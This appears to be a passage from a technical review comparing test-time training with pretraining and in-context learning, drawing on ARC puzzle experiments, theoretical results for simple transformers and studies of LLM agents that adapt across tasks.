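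The argument also helps the case for TTT less than its supporters might hope, because both approaches depend on earlier knowledge and clear feedback. NVARC's small model trained on millions of ARC-like samples before it was tested, and TTT on labelled pairs needs definite outputs just as much as a program checker does. A fairer test would compare one model with and without weight updates on puzzles that people find as easy as ARC's, presented in a format with no public history. If the frozen version scored much lower than it did on ARC and training on the pairs restored its score, that would be good evidence that weight updates can supply what pretraining left out.

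## How much of the result comes from earlier training

Accounts differ on whether a test-time update teaches the model the puzzle's rule or only selects among skills the model learned in earlier training. Final scores from the leading TTT systems can't show which is right, because most of those systems were trained on many similar puzzles beforehand.

### What each answer predicts

Bayes' rule gives a rough way to describe the difference:

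P(rule | pairs) ∝ P(rule) × P(pairs | rule)

P(rule) is how strongly a system favours a rule before it sees any demonstration pairs, and P(pairs | rule) is how well the rule fits them. A neural network doesn't compute these, but its earlier training and its design make some rules easier to reach than others. Selecting one rule from a million known ones takes only about 20 bits of information (log₂ 1,000,000), and the three output grids of the small mirror puzzle hold up to 90 bits. But if P(rule) is zero, the system can't select that rule however many pairs it sees.

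If the update only selects a skill the network already has, it should achieve almost nothing in a network with no earlier training. A very small update, just enough to indicate the right skill, should do nearly as well as changing all the weights, and the network should fail to learn rules unlike anything in its earlier training. If the update teaches new skills, a network should be able to learn some rules from random weights, and earlier training should mainly save time.

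Cole and Osman consider long training on ARC-like puzzles indispensable. They hypothesise that it establishes basic concepts in the network's early layers, which leaves room for new features to form during TTT. A large drop in score after removing that training would therefore not prove that the TTT update only selects among features the network already has.

### Varying both kinds of training

In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck varied the two kinds of training separately for VARC and TRM, on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. What they call pretraining is in-domain training on the public training tasks, with no internet text. They define the budget for either stage as

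B = D × V × P

where D is the number of original demonstration pairs, V is the number of variants of each task (including the original) and P is the average number of times the network sees each variant. For a puzzle with three pairs, VARC normally uses 51 variants, 100 times each, which gives 3 × 51 × 100 = 15,300 presentations. TRM's usual 1,001 variants give 300,300. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck also swapped the numbers of variants, so that the network saw each of 1,001 variants only about five times, or each of 51 variants nearly 2,000 times.

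The public training tasks supply 1,302 pairs for the earlier training. Each network had either no earlier training or one of four amounts, which combined 51 or 1,001 variants with 40 million or 130 million presentations. Crossing these five options with the four TTT budgets gives 20 settings per network.

VARC also had to do without the roughly 400,000 RE-ARC pairs it normally trains on, and TRM could no longer train on all the test puzzles together. Each network adapted to one test puzzle at a time and was reset after each one. The tables give the percentage of tasks solved (pass@2), with the number of TTT variants in brackets.

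| VARC: earlier training | 15,300 (51) | 15,300 (1,001) | 300,300 (51) | 300,300 (1,001) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.12 | 16.13 | 34.38 | 35.50 |
| 51 variants, 40 million | 34.88 | 32.37 | 39.37 | 39.25 |
| 51 variants, 130 million | 34.25 | 33.12 | 40.00 | 36.75 |
| 1,001 variants, 40 million | 28.75 | 28.63 | 35.75 | 35.13 |
| 1,001 variants, 130 million | 29.75 | 30.13 | 32.37 | 33.75 |

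| TRM: earlier training | 15,300 (51) | 15,300 (1,001) | 300,300 (51) | 300,300 (1,001) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.38 | 1.87 | 10.37 | 19.63 |
| 51 variants, 40 million | 28.00 | 29.63 | 33.00 | 33.37 |
| 51 variants, 130 million | 29.00 | 31.37 | 33.37 | 37.50 |
| 1,001 variants, 40 million | 28.00 | 28.75 | 33.75 | 34.63 |
| 1,001 variants, 130 million | 31.87 | 32.25 | 35.13 | 35.75 |

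VARC's best score rose from 35.50% without earlier training to 40.00% with it, a gain of only 18 puzzles. TRM's best score rose from 19.63% to 37.50%. Both gaps slightly overstate the benefit of earlier training, because each score with it is the best of sixteen runs and each score without it is the best of four.

The 35.50% is hard to explain if the update only selects among skills the network already has, because this network had no trained skills. Hu and colleagues had previously reported 26.4% for VARC without the first stage of training, and Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck got almost the same with a similar budget. Training about twenty times longer on each puzzle, with more variants, added another nine points.

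Earlier training saved a lot of time. VARC reached 34.88% after 87 GPU-hours of earlier training and 12 hours of TTT across all 400 puzzles. Without earlier training, it needed 191 hours of TTT to reach 34.38%. TRM depended much more on its earlier training, and with the smaller TTT budget it solved almost nothing when it started from random weights.

More earlier training did not always help. Increasing the number of presentations from 40 million to 130 million helped TRM in all eight comparisons but VARC in only four. Using 1,001 variants in the earlier stage instead of 51 lowered VARC's score every time, and in three of those settings the score was lower than with no earlier training. A longer TTT run raised both networks' scores in every comparison, typically by five or six points.

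TRM's 19.63% also helps with an open question about HRM, the network that TRM simplified. ARC Prize had found that HRM kept most of its score when it trained only on the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs, and credited test-time training. The blog post *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis* questions that explanation. According to the post, ARC Prize had proposed a stricter test, training on a single evaluation task, and guessed that the score would be close to CompressARC's, which the post gives as 21%. TRM's score comes from essentially that test and is close to the guess. It is a little under half of the 44.6% TRM scored when it trained on many puzzles together.

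Each figure in the tables comes from one run, so Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck advise caution about small differences. They tested only ARC-AGI-1. VARC also has more than twice as many weights as TRM, so the tables can't be used to tell which design is better. The most important limit here is the missing RE-ARC data. With that data and the smaller TTT budget, VARC scored 54.5% in the original work. Its best result from random weights is about two-thirds of that, so the 4.5-point gap understates what good in-domain training can add.

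### A pretrained TRM in the 2025 contest

McGovern's contest version of TRM provides evidence on the same question from the harder ARC-AGI-2. To fit the contest's time limit, McGovern first trained the network on public puzzles. This earlier stage covered 1,280 tasks and took 48 hours on four H100 graphics processors, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*. The network then scored 10% on the public evaluation tasks, though it had trained on their demonstration pairs. During the contest, McGovern trained it for another 12,500 steps on the hidden puzzles, and it scored 6.67% on the semi-private set. A network started from random weights scores close to zero after the same number of steps.

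The earlier training carried over to new puzzles, but the 6.67% score represents only eight of 120 puzzles. Resubmitting the same pretrained network with small changes in procedure gave scores as low as 3.33%, or four puzzles. Two attempts to improve the earlier training also scored lower. A network trained for twice as many passes on slightly more data scored 4.25%, and one trained for ten times as many passes on only 230 hard tasks scored 1.27%. The easier public puzzles may teach useful concepts, though McGovern can't rule out noise.

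McGovern also tested how much of the network had to change. TRM needs a new embedding for every new puzzle. If the rest of the network already had the necessary skills, training the new embedding should be enough to select them. In trials on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, with a network pretrained on ARC-AGI-1, training only the embeddings scored near zero. Updating all the weights worked best, with or without a first phase on the embeddings alone. This suggests that test-time training does more than select existing skills, at least in a network this small and on puzzles harder than those it had learned from.

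### Training only the embedding

VARC did much better on the same kind of test. Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, froze the trained VARC network and adjusted only the 512 numbers that represent the puzzle, less than 0.01% of the model's parameters. This solved 17.2% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, compared with 53.8% when they updated everything. Selection alone therefore seems to solve about a third as many puzzles as full TTT.

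That share could be too low, because the frozen network may contain skills that a single embedding can't reach. Trying eight embeddings and keeping the one that fitted best raised the score to 18.5%, and applying two in sequence raised it to 20.3%. Both scores are still far below 53.8%.

To test which rules an embedding can reach, Deliège and colleagues built simple puzzles in which one coloured cell moves up to five places horizontally and up to five vertically, giving 11 × 11 = 121 possible moves, including no move at all. They trained VARC on some of the moves, then tried to reach the others by changing only the embedding. VARC could usually produce a new combination of familiar distances if its training included at least two moves with the same horizontal distance and two with the same vertical distance. It couldn't go beyond the distances in its training moves. For example, after learning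 to move a cell one place and three places to the right, it had no embedding that would move a cell four places.

When the ordinary VARC, trained on ARC and RE-ARC, was given these moves, changing the embedding alone solved only 19.8% of them, but updating the network's weights solved all of them. The update could therefore teach the network rules that it could not learn through the embedding while its weights were frozen. These rules were much simpler than ARC's, and each puzzle had ten example pairs, where ARC usually has about three.

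### New combinations of familiar operations

Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, tested a language model and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Ouellette first trained the model on 14 simple tasks, such as flipping a grid, shifting it by one cell or turning its coloured cells green. The test used seven new tasks that combined the same operations, such as shifting a grid to the right and then colouring it green. Ouellette wrote all the tasks and therefore knew which rules that training had covered.

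| Version of the model | Test puzzles solved |
| --- | --- |
| Broad pretraining, with TTT | 90% |
| Broad pretraining, no TTT | 50% |
| Random starting weights, with TTT and all variants | 36% |
| Random starting weights, with TTT but without variants that reproduce the test rules | 10% |

The pretraining data for the model, Qwen2-0.5B, probably included similar operations, since code often shifts or flips tables of numbers. TTT raised the model's score by 40 points, but it helped the version that started from random weights only a little unless the variants revealed the rules. Ouellette concludes that TTT mainly brings out knowledge the model has but fails to use, and finds no substantial evidence that it teaches new rules.

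The first half of that conclusion fits the data well. The second half depends on how much training the model got. Ouellette allowed three minutes per puzzle, enough for at most about 60 updates, or fewer than 2,000 presentations even with the largest batches tried. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's networks got 15,300 or 300,300 presentations, and the larger number made the biggest difference to networks that started from random weights. Three minutes may be too short to teach a rule to a network with so little earlier training.

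The 14 training tasks contained enough information to solve the new ones. Ouellette also trained a program-writing network from random weights, and it solved 80% of the test puzzles. This network ran each step before choosing the next and searched for combinations explicitly, while TTT had to find them by gradient descent.

### Wrong outputs and missing examples

In one test, TTT helped only when the demonstration outputs were correct, which suggests that the gain didn't come just from familiarity with grids or from extra training of any kind. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, used a compressed version of the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on 40 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. They trained a new adapter for each task on its demonstration pairs and variants of them. The model solved 2% of the tasks without TTT and 10% with it. When they replaced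 the outputs with wrong ones in the same format, it solved 2% again.

The whole effect amounts to about three puzzles in a single run of 40 tasks. The same test gave a clearer result on List Functions, a benchmark where the model must work out a hidden rule that turns one list into another. On 60 functions, the score was 35% without TTT, 69% with it, and 3% with wrong outputs. On a third benchmark, where the model must carry out 29 classic algorithms, the score was 9% without TTT, 17% with it, and 4% with wrong outputs.

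The correct outputs matter, but this doesn't show whether the update teaches the model a new skill or selects one it already has, because selecting the right skill also requires correct outputs. Training on wrong outputs isn't a neutral comparison. On List Functions, it left the model far worse than no training did, so it must have damaged an ability the model already had.

An experiment with games avoids that problem by leaving out the relevant examples instead of corrupting them. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) adapts VARC to the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. The resulting network, WARC, processes a recording of a person playing. It predicts the next frame after each action, then updates its weights on the actual result. The score covers only cells changed by one of the game's recurring rules, such as a tile rotating whatever lands on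 it.

WARC predicted 69.1% of those cells correctly, averaged over 69 rules. It scored 18.4% without updates during the game and 35.0% without earlier training on other games. Its score with both is higher than the other two scores added together. Earlier training made the most difference at the start. Over the first four repetitions of a rule, WARC scored about 42% with it and 14% without it.

Onoda and colleagues then removed from the training data every moment in which a given rule operated, while keeping the number of updates the same. WARC's accuracy on that rule stayed close to the frozen network's. The gain therefore came from training on examples of the rule, and general practice at the game contributed very little. WARC also generalized beyond those examples to key presses in new places, where it correctly predicted about 80% of the changed cells after 10 to 19 repetitions, though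 what it learned about clicks transferred less well to the next level. Cole and Osman's middle position, that earlier training prepares the network and the updates then teach it the rule, explains this pattern better than pure selection does.

### Knowledge that people supply

A network's design can give it a head start even when its weights are random. Without earlier training, VARC solved 26.12% of the puzzles and TRM solved 2.38%, using 51 variants and the smaller TTT budget. Both networks saw the same pairs the same number of times, so the difference must come from what their developers built, including the networks' size, their training procedures and the way VARC treats a grid as a picture. In the terms used above, developers set P(rule) by hand when they choose a design.

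Choosing task variants does the same. Adding rotated copies to the training data tells the network that a rule f and its rotated version are equally plausible, or

P(f) = P(t ∘ f ∘ t⁻¹)

for each transformation t. Nothing in the three pairs establishes this. The developer knows it from experience with ARC puzzles.

In Ouellette's experiment, variants made by mirroring the training puzzles put a supposedly new rule into the training data. One of the test rules shifts every coloured cell one place to the left, and the original training tasks include a shift to the right but none to the left. Mirroring both grids of a right-shift puzzle produces a left-shift puzzle. The network that started from random weights solved 90% of the left-shift puzzles with these variants and none without them. WARC's training program rotates the game frames and relabels the four movement keys to match, which works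 only if those keys move something in four directions.

Generated puzzles can contain even more human knowledge. The 18-million-weight network in *TraceViT* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) scored 67.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 24.3% on ARC-AGI-2 with no internet text in its own training. It works out its answer in six steps. To teach it what the intermediate grids should look like, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.5, a commercial language model, rewrite existing puzzle programs as sequences of single actions, and people reviewed every rewritten program. This produced intermediate grids for about 271,000 of the 400,000 RE-ARC pairs. For ARC-AGI-2, Liu and colleagues also decided by hand, for each task, whether swapping colours would change the rule.

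A network that was never trained on web pages therefore learned partly from solutions that a broadly pretrained model wrote, but in this case the solutions added little. In a smaller version of TraceViT, the intermediate grids from these solutions raised the ARC-AGI-1 score from 63.9% to 65.5%. Without the extra parts that keep the examples and objects available at every step, the grids lowered the score from 62.3% to 61.6%.

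A generator also covers only the kinds of puzzles its author thought to include. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained language models on families of generated puzzles. The models could do well on new puzzles from the same families, but their accuracy fell sharply when the grid size changed, even though the rule stayed the same.

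All this knowledge is in the system before it receives the test puzzle, and it makes some rules easier to learn than others, so it is reasonable to count it as a form of earlier training. Leaving it out of the comparison would make the small networks seem to learn from much less than they do.

Defenders of small models can reply that every learner needs some assumptions, because infinitely many rules fit any three pairs. They can also argue that small models make few assumptions and that these are open to inspection. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck chose networks they could train from scratch partly because nobody outside the companies that build large language models knows exactly what those models were trained on. With a small network, a researcher can remove one kind of variant or one part of the design and measure the difference.

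This is a good argument for using small networks as scientific instruments, but a less convincing one for using them on other tasks, where somebody would have to find the right assumptions again. Broad pretraining may supply some of those assumptions with less effort. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck describe Nat-ARC, which starts from a vision model trained on ordinary photographs and fine-tunes it on each puzzle. Pretraining on photographs gave it better results than a VARC-like network, although the photographs contain no ARC puzzles.

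### A thousand examples for a large model

There is a similar debate about training large language models on small datasets. In the best-known case, s1 (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025), researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions, each with a written chain of reasoning. The model became much better at competition mathematics. The training happened once, before use, so this was not TTT, but it raises the same question of whether so little data can teach a model anything new.

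TRM learned Sudoku from random weights with a thousand puzzles, but Sudoku has one short set of rules. Competition mathematics uses too many methods for a thousand worked solutions to cover, so s1 must have learned most of its mathematics in pretraining. The solutions could still have taught it to work at greater length and check its steps, and those may have been the only skills it lacked.

A little arithmetic shows how training can look like teaching when it only brings out an ability. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, it will usually fail when it has one try. In 50 independent tries, its chance of succeeding at least once is

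1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

Training that raises the chance of a correct solution from 5% to 60% adds no solution that the model couldn't already produce. Ouellette cites Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning works this way, making correct chains of reasoning more likely without adding new ones. Ouellette also cites Sun and Dredze (2025), who fine-tuned a language model from several points in its pretraining and found that further pretraining produced gains that became visible only after fine-tuning. Akyürek and colleagues had seen something similar on ARC, where models that scored about the same when frozen scored differently after TTT.

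Schwoebel and colleagues trained one adapter on 128 list functions, froze it, and tested it on 60 functions that were not in its training data. It scored 40%, compared with 6% for an adapter trained on the same inputs with random outputs and 0% for the original model. Much of the 40% could come from an ability the model already had, with the adapter teaching it to answer in the right format. The original model scored 0% because it wrote an explanation when the scoring program expected a bare list, and in their test-time training experiment on the same benchmark, a model with no extra training scored 35%. The prompts and functions may have differed between the two experiments, so the 40% and 35% aren't strictly comparable.

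How much a model gains also depends on what it can already do. In another of their experiments, models had to diagnose invented diseases from symptom lists in the prompt. After fine-tuning on 60 simulated medical specialties, a model with half a billion weights improved from 37% to 66% on 20 new specialties, while one with 32 billion improved only from 78% to 81%. The larger model was already close to the 86% scored by a solver that applied the rules perfectly. In contrast, the stronger model benefited more when two models of similar size trained on their own programs, keeping only those that passed a set of tests. The stronger one improved from 80% to 85% on 40 new problems, while the weaker one fell from 57% to 50%, possibly because it had fewer and poorer solutions to learn from.

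Training on a small dataset can hide an ability a model already has, as well as bring one out. Nguyen and Trinh's reasoning model solved far fewer puzzles after they added ready-made explanations to its training data. Fewer than 1,300 examples seem unlikely to have erased what the model knew about grids.

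## Whether updating weights beats giving the model the same examples to read

Test-time training and in-context learning can use the same solved examples, so a weight update gives the model no information that it couldn't get from its input. If the update works better, the frozen model must be using the examples poorly. The two main explanations are that a model trained to cover every subject may be too imprecise about the few concepts a task needs, and that its earlier training may have taught it a way of using examples that doesn't suit the new task.

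### Too many concepts for one set of weights

Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Specialization after Generalization*, argue that even very large models have too little capacity to represent every concept accurately at once, and that a test-time update can make the model temporarily worse at irrelevant concepts and better at the ones it needs. If so, TTT could improve a model's answers on familiar material, even if the model trains only on examples it has already seen.

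The theory assumes that a network represents each concept, such as "striped" or "metallic", as a direction in its internal activations. Each input involves at most s of the d₁ possible concepts, and the right answer is a weighted sum of the concepts present:

f(x) = w · Φ(x)

Here Φ(x) lists the strength of every concept in the input x, and w holds the weight of each concept in the answer. The network has only d₂ features to represent these concepts. Since d₂ is far smaller than d₁, the directions of different concepts have to overlap.

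A case with three concepts and two features shows why that causes trouble. Suppose the features are (1, 0) when concept A is present, (0, 1) for B and (0.6, 0.8) for C, and the right answer is always 1. The network multiplies each feature by its own weight and adds the results. Both weights must be 1 to get A and B right, but then the network outputs 1.4 for C. The weights with the smallest total squared error are 0.88 and 0.84.

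| Weights | Answer for A | Answer for B | Answer for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best compromise (0.88, 0.84) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 1.20 |
| After one update on C (0.76, 0.68) | 0.76 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The update is an ordinary gradient step with a learning rate of 1. The answer for C was 0.2 too high, so the step subtracts 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the weights. The model's answer for C is now exactly right, but its answers for A and B are worse. That does no harm if the program discards the update afterwards.

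Hübotter and colleagues prove that if the concepts point in random directions, the best single set of weights has an average squared error of

1 − d₂/d₁

while a local fit can get any one concept exactly right. Always answering 0 would give an error of 1. With 512 features and 4,096 concepts, the error is 0.875, so the compromise is barely better than useless. A constant term would rescue this particular example, because the right answer never changes, but the same calculation works for any fixed set of answers.

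For noisy data, they prove that fitting the model to k similar examples gives a squared error of at most a constant times

σ² × s × log(d₁/s) / k

plus some terms for imperfect neighbours, where σ² is the variance of the noise. With 16 active concepts out of 4,096, doubling the total number of concepts raises this quantity by only an eighth, while doubling the number of examples halves it. However, k can't grow without limit, because more distant examples bring in irrelevant concepts.

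The result depends on several assumptions. Inputs that the network represents similarly must share concepts, a few concepts must explain the answers for all of them, and the features must keep enough information to express that local explanation. The examples must also be varied enough to separate the concepts. Finally, the update must find a solution that uses few concepts. The proof imposes this constraint but ordinary TTT does not, so the theorem covers an idealised version of the method.

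Hübotter and colleagues looked for evidence of these assumptions in an image model with 512 features. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each photograph's features as a combination of 16 concepts drawn from a learned set of 4,096. For each test photograph, they then trained a small classifier on its 50 nearest neighbours from the training set. About 180 concepts were active among the neighbours, but a classifier restricted to about 40 of them scored 72.6%, as high as one trained on all the features. The two classifiers gave the same prediction for about 89% of photographs. This supports the assumption that only a few concepts matter in each neighbourhood, though the frozen classifier scored only about one point lower.

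### How the gain changes with model size

In Hübotter and colleagues' main experiments, local training raised accuracy from 78.3% to 79.4% on photographs from ImageNet and from 98.6% to 99.0% on handwritten digits. When they tested ten of the locally trained digit classifiers on all the digits, accuracy fell to 36.4%. As the theory predicts, those classifiers had lost most of their general ability in exchange for a small gain on their own neighbourhood. The same test on ImageNet gave 77.0%, a much smaller loss.

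They also tested Qwen2.5 language models, starting with half a billion weights. For each test passage, they retrieved the 50 most similar passages from a collection of 210 million and trained the model for one gradient step on each. This improved the models' predictions of the text at every size they trained, up to 7 billion weights, but the gain shrank as the models grew. The digit and photograph classifiers showed the same pattern. This is what we would expect if test-time training helps because models lack capacity, since a larger model has less need to compromise.

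A system can also gain some of this specialisation before use. Hübotter and colleagues trained many digit classifiers, each on a different region of the data, and sent each test image to the nearest one. As the number of classifiers grew, their accuracy approached that of TTT, without any training at test time.

These experiments compare training on the neighbours with not using them at all. None of them put the neighbours into a frozen model's input, so they don't show whether the language models would have gained as much from reading the same 50 passages.

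### What the proofs for simple transformers compare

Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, do analyse a model that reads its examples. In their setting, each input x is a list of d random numbers, and the correct output is a weighted sum, y = β · x. The hidden weights β change from task to task. The model is a transformer with one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the usual mechanism, and it predicts

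ŷ = xᵀ W Xᵀ y

where X and y hold the n solved examples in its input and W is the matrix of trained weights. If pretraining covers all directions of β equally, the best W makes this prediction the same as one gradient step on the examples, starting from β = 0. Reading is therefore already a kind of learning in this model, although W doesn't change.

For large n and d, the frozen model's error is about d/(n + d) of the error from always answering zero. Gozeten and colleagues then take a single gradient step on W, using k more solved examples. With the best step size, this lowers the error by about

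k/(k + d) × d³/(n + d)³

on the same scale. The gain grows with the number of training examples and falls steeply with the number that the model already reads.

In the comparison, the trained model gets k examples that the frozen model does not. If a frozen model also reads those examples, and its pretraining used inputs of that length, its error is about d/(n + k + d). The table shows the errors for k = d.

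| Examples in the input | Frozen, reads n | Reads n, trains on d more | Frozen, reads n + d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n = d/4 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| n = d | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| n = 3d | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Reading all the examples wins in every row, and for every n and k, because (1 + k/d)(1 + n/d)² is always larger than 1 + (n + k)/d. So in the simplest version of the theory, TTT beats reading fewer examples but doesn't beat reading the same ones.

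The answer changes when pretraining doesn't match the new task. Suppose the first of the d numbers never affected the output in pretraining, so the best W ignores it. If the new task depends only on that number, the frozen model does no better than answering zero, however many examples it reads. A gradient step can change W so that the model starts using the number. This is the same situation as the previous section's rule with a prior probability of zero. The theorem's general form includes a term for the mismatch between W and the task, and TTT gains more as that term grows.

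Gozeten and colleagues also found that with enough training examples, a step from W = 0 beats a step from the pretrained weights. When n is half of d, this happens once k passes about 0.9d. They explain that a single step can only add a simple correction to the pretrained matrix. The result is therefore weak evidence against pretraining for systems that take hundreds of steps, though small GPT-2-style networks behaved similarly when trained on the same kind of data with a shift between pretraining and test.

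Their practical test used TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to classify table rows from labeled examples in its input. After TTT, TabPFN with 200 examples in its input nearly matched the frozen version with 1,000. TTT therefore makes each later prediction faster, because the model has fewer examples to process. It doesn't reduce the amount of data needed, since the training itself used 1,000 examples.

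The proof covers only a single layer of linear attention, noiseless answers and one gradient step, so it omits much that matters in practice. It also assumes that the examples in the input are separate from those used for training, whereas in the leave-one-out tasks of ARC systems, every pair can serve as both.

Kuwataka and Suzuki (2025), in *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions*, extend the theory to a one-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention. The output is now y = g(β · x) plus noise, where the direction β and the polynomial curve g both change between tasks. A frozen model of this kind can work out β from the examples, but its later layer has learned a fixed response that is hard to adjust to a new curve. The attention layer also mixes in unwanted powers of β · x, which leave an error that more examples don't remove. In Kuwataka and Suzuki's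 version of TTT, the model finds β with a small adapter and retrains the later layer on the new task. They prove that the error then approaches the noise level as the network width and the number of examples grow.

Their trained model makes its final prediction without reading any examples, but on ARC, Akyürek and colleagues' model did much worse without the solved pairs in its input. Kuwataka and Suzuki suggest that the results differ because keeping examples in the input helps when data are scarce and hurts only when they are plentiful. ARC data are scarce, with about three solved pairs per puzzle.

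Both proofs concern specific small models, and neither rules out that a deep transformer could learn the same tasks by reading the examples. Still, they indicate that an update should help most when the frozen weights can't turn the examples into the right kind of answer.

### Agents that keep their past attempts

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on realistic work in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* They tested Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion weights, on 109 tasks in four environments. The tasks were fixing bugs in xarray (a Python library), managing files through a set of apps, measuring temperatures and melting points in a simulated laboratory, and repairing queries to a financial database. The model acted step by step, without a reasoning model's long chain of thought.

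Mirtaheri and colleagues gave the agent tasks from the same environment, one after another. The agent made 16 attempts at each task, and they scored these attempts before letting the agent learn from them, so the score measured how much the earlier tasks helped with the next one. They ran every method on five orders of the tasks.

For in-context learning, a program added earlier attempts and their results to the model's input, up to about 76,000 tokens. The best version kept at most one successful attempt per task and stopped adding attempts once it reached the limit. For weight updates, the team trained an adapter with either GRPO or SDPO. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, compares the 16 attempts and makes the actions in the better-scoring ones more likely. SDPO trains the model to imitate how it behaves when it can also see a successful attempt or feedback on its failure.

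| Method | Code library | File apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen, no past attempts | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| SDPO updates only | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| GRPO updates only | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Past attempts in the input | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Past attempts and SDPO | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
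| Past attempts and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Reading past attempts raised the average by about 21 points, while the better kind of weight update raised it by 8. GRPO alone did as well as reading only on the database tasks. Reading helped even with few past attempts. In one version of the method, the code library ran out of space after about three earlier tasks, but success still rose from 13.4% to 35.6%.

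GRPO raised the average under all four methods of choosing which past attempts to keep, by between 1.1 and 6.3 points. The largest gain came with the weakest method and appeared in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. With the best method, GRPO added 2.2 points, which on its own could be noise because each average has a standard error of about one point. SDPO helped with two of the four methods and hurt with the other two.

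### Skipped checks

Past attempts made the agent faster but more careless. An agent that had seen how the apps worked stopped looking up their documentation, which saved time. On the database tasks, it also more often submitted queries without running them first. With GRPO added, the agent still skipped the documentation but went back to testing its queries. On the other tasks, it checked its results more often, for example by running the same test before and after changing code.

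In one task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four housemates. When given only past attempts to read, it asked each of the others for $31.25 and finished. When its weights were also updated with GRPO, it calculated the correct $29.75 and read back the payment requests before finishing. It succeeded in all 16 attempts at this task with the updates and in 10 of 16 without them.

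Imitating a successful attempt can teach an agent to skip a check that happened not to matter that time. A reward that depends on the result can correct this, because some attempts that skip the check fail. Mirtaheri and colleagues give a similar explanation, but they didn't force or forbid the checks, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from checking. In one database task, the agent trained with GRPO tested its query in all 16 attempts and succeeded twice, while the agent trained with SDPO never tested its query and succeeded six times.

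They also tested two of the final agents with either the adapter or the past attempts removed. On the code library tasks, one complete agent solved 43.8%, compared with 32.1% with the adapter alone and 23.6% with the past attempts alone, so its weights held something useful that wasn't in its input. However, it had already practised on these tasks and may have memorised parts of the solutions.

This result comes from one model with particular settings, and other comparisons have found the opposite. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite Fallah and colleagues (2026), who found that weight updates beat in-context learning on an adversarial test of following instructions. SDPO received 48 attempts and three updates per task, while GRPO received 32 attempts and eight updates, so the results compare these specific setups more than they compare reading with training in general.

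### Taking gradient steps while reading

*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) measured a much simpler update in open models with 1.7 to 27 billion weights. The model reads a long document in chunks of 128 tokens, with only about the last 2,000 tokens in view. After it predicts each chunk, one gradient step updates a small part of its later layers. The program restores the original weights before the next document.

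On books, taking gradient steps on the text lowered the prediction loss of three models with standard attention by 5% to 8%. A frozen Qwen3-1.7B had a loss of 3.093 with the short window and 3.091 with 32,000 tokens of the book in view, so reading more barely helped. With the gradient steps and the short window, the loss was 2.922, so training on the text helped much more than reading it.

Although the updates improved prediction, they didn't help the model recall what it had read. RULER tests whether a model can retrieve facts hidden in a long text. Qwen3.8-27B, the reasoning model from the ARC contest runs, scored 87% with the whole text in its input and 40% with only the last part. After gradient steps on the whole text, it scored 38%. Seven other tests of long documents and factual recall gave similar results. Saka concludes that the updates teach vocabulary and style, which help predict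 almost every token, but don't store facts in a form the model can look up.

The gain also depended on the architecture. Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.8-27B gained less than 1%, compared with 8% for Qwen3-4B. The newer models replace three of every four attention layers with layers that keep fast weights, a small internal memory that changes with each token. Saka argues that these layers already do the adapting that a gradient step would add. That is plausible, but the models come from different releases and probably also differ in training data. Mirtaheri's Qwen3.5-9B, from the same hybrid family, gained 8 points from GRPO, so the limit seems to apply only to this kind of update.

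### The kind of training matters

Saka also tried to teach models a specific task, CaseHOLD, which involves matching court cases to the legal rules they established. Training on four solved examples made no difference to either of two models. The 27-billion-weight model scored 73% before and 72% after. Qwen3-8B scored 69.0% without examples, 66.5% after reading a few, and 77.5% with an adapter trained on 1,024 labelled examples. The test had only 200 questions, so the size of that gain is uncertain, but it suggests that updating the weights with enough examples can help where a short prompt doesn't.

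A second experiment used hidden rules about sets of three whole numbers. The score was the chance that the model ranks a random set that obeys the rule above one that breaks it, so guessing gives 0.5. When Saka trained the model repeatedly on a sentence stating the rule, it could reproduce the sentence perfectly but still scored 0.50. Another method had the model judge new sets with the rule in its prompt, then trained an adapter to give the same judgments without the rule. This raised Qwen3-8B's score to 0.83, compared with 0.84 when the rule was in its prompt. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.88 either way.

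This second method copies what the model already does when it reads the rule, so we shouldn't expect it to beat reading the rule. Doing better requires training on something that corrects the model's mistakes. When Saka trained on the true answers instead of the model's own judgments, Qwen3-8B scored 0.97, compared with 0.88 on the same games with the rule in its prompt. An adapter trained at a higher rate reached 0.995, but its score for following a different rule given in the prompt fell from 0.77 to 0.59.

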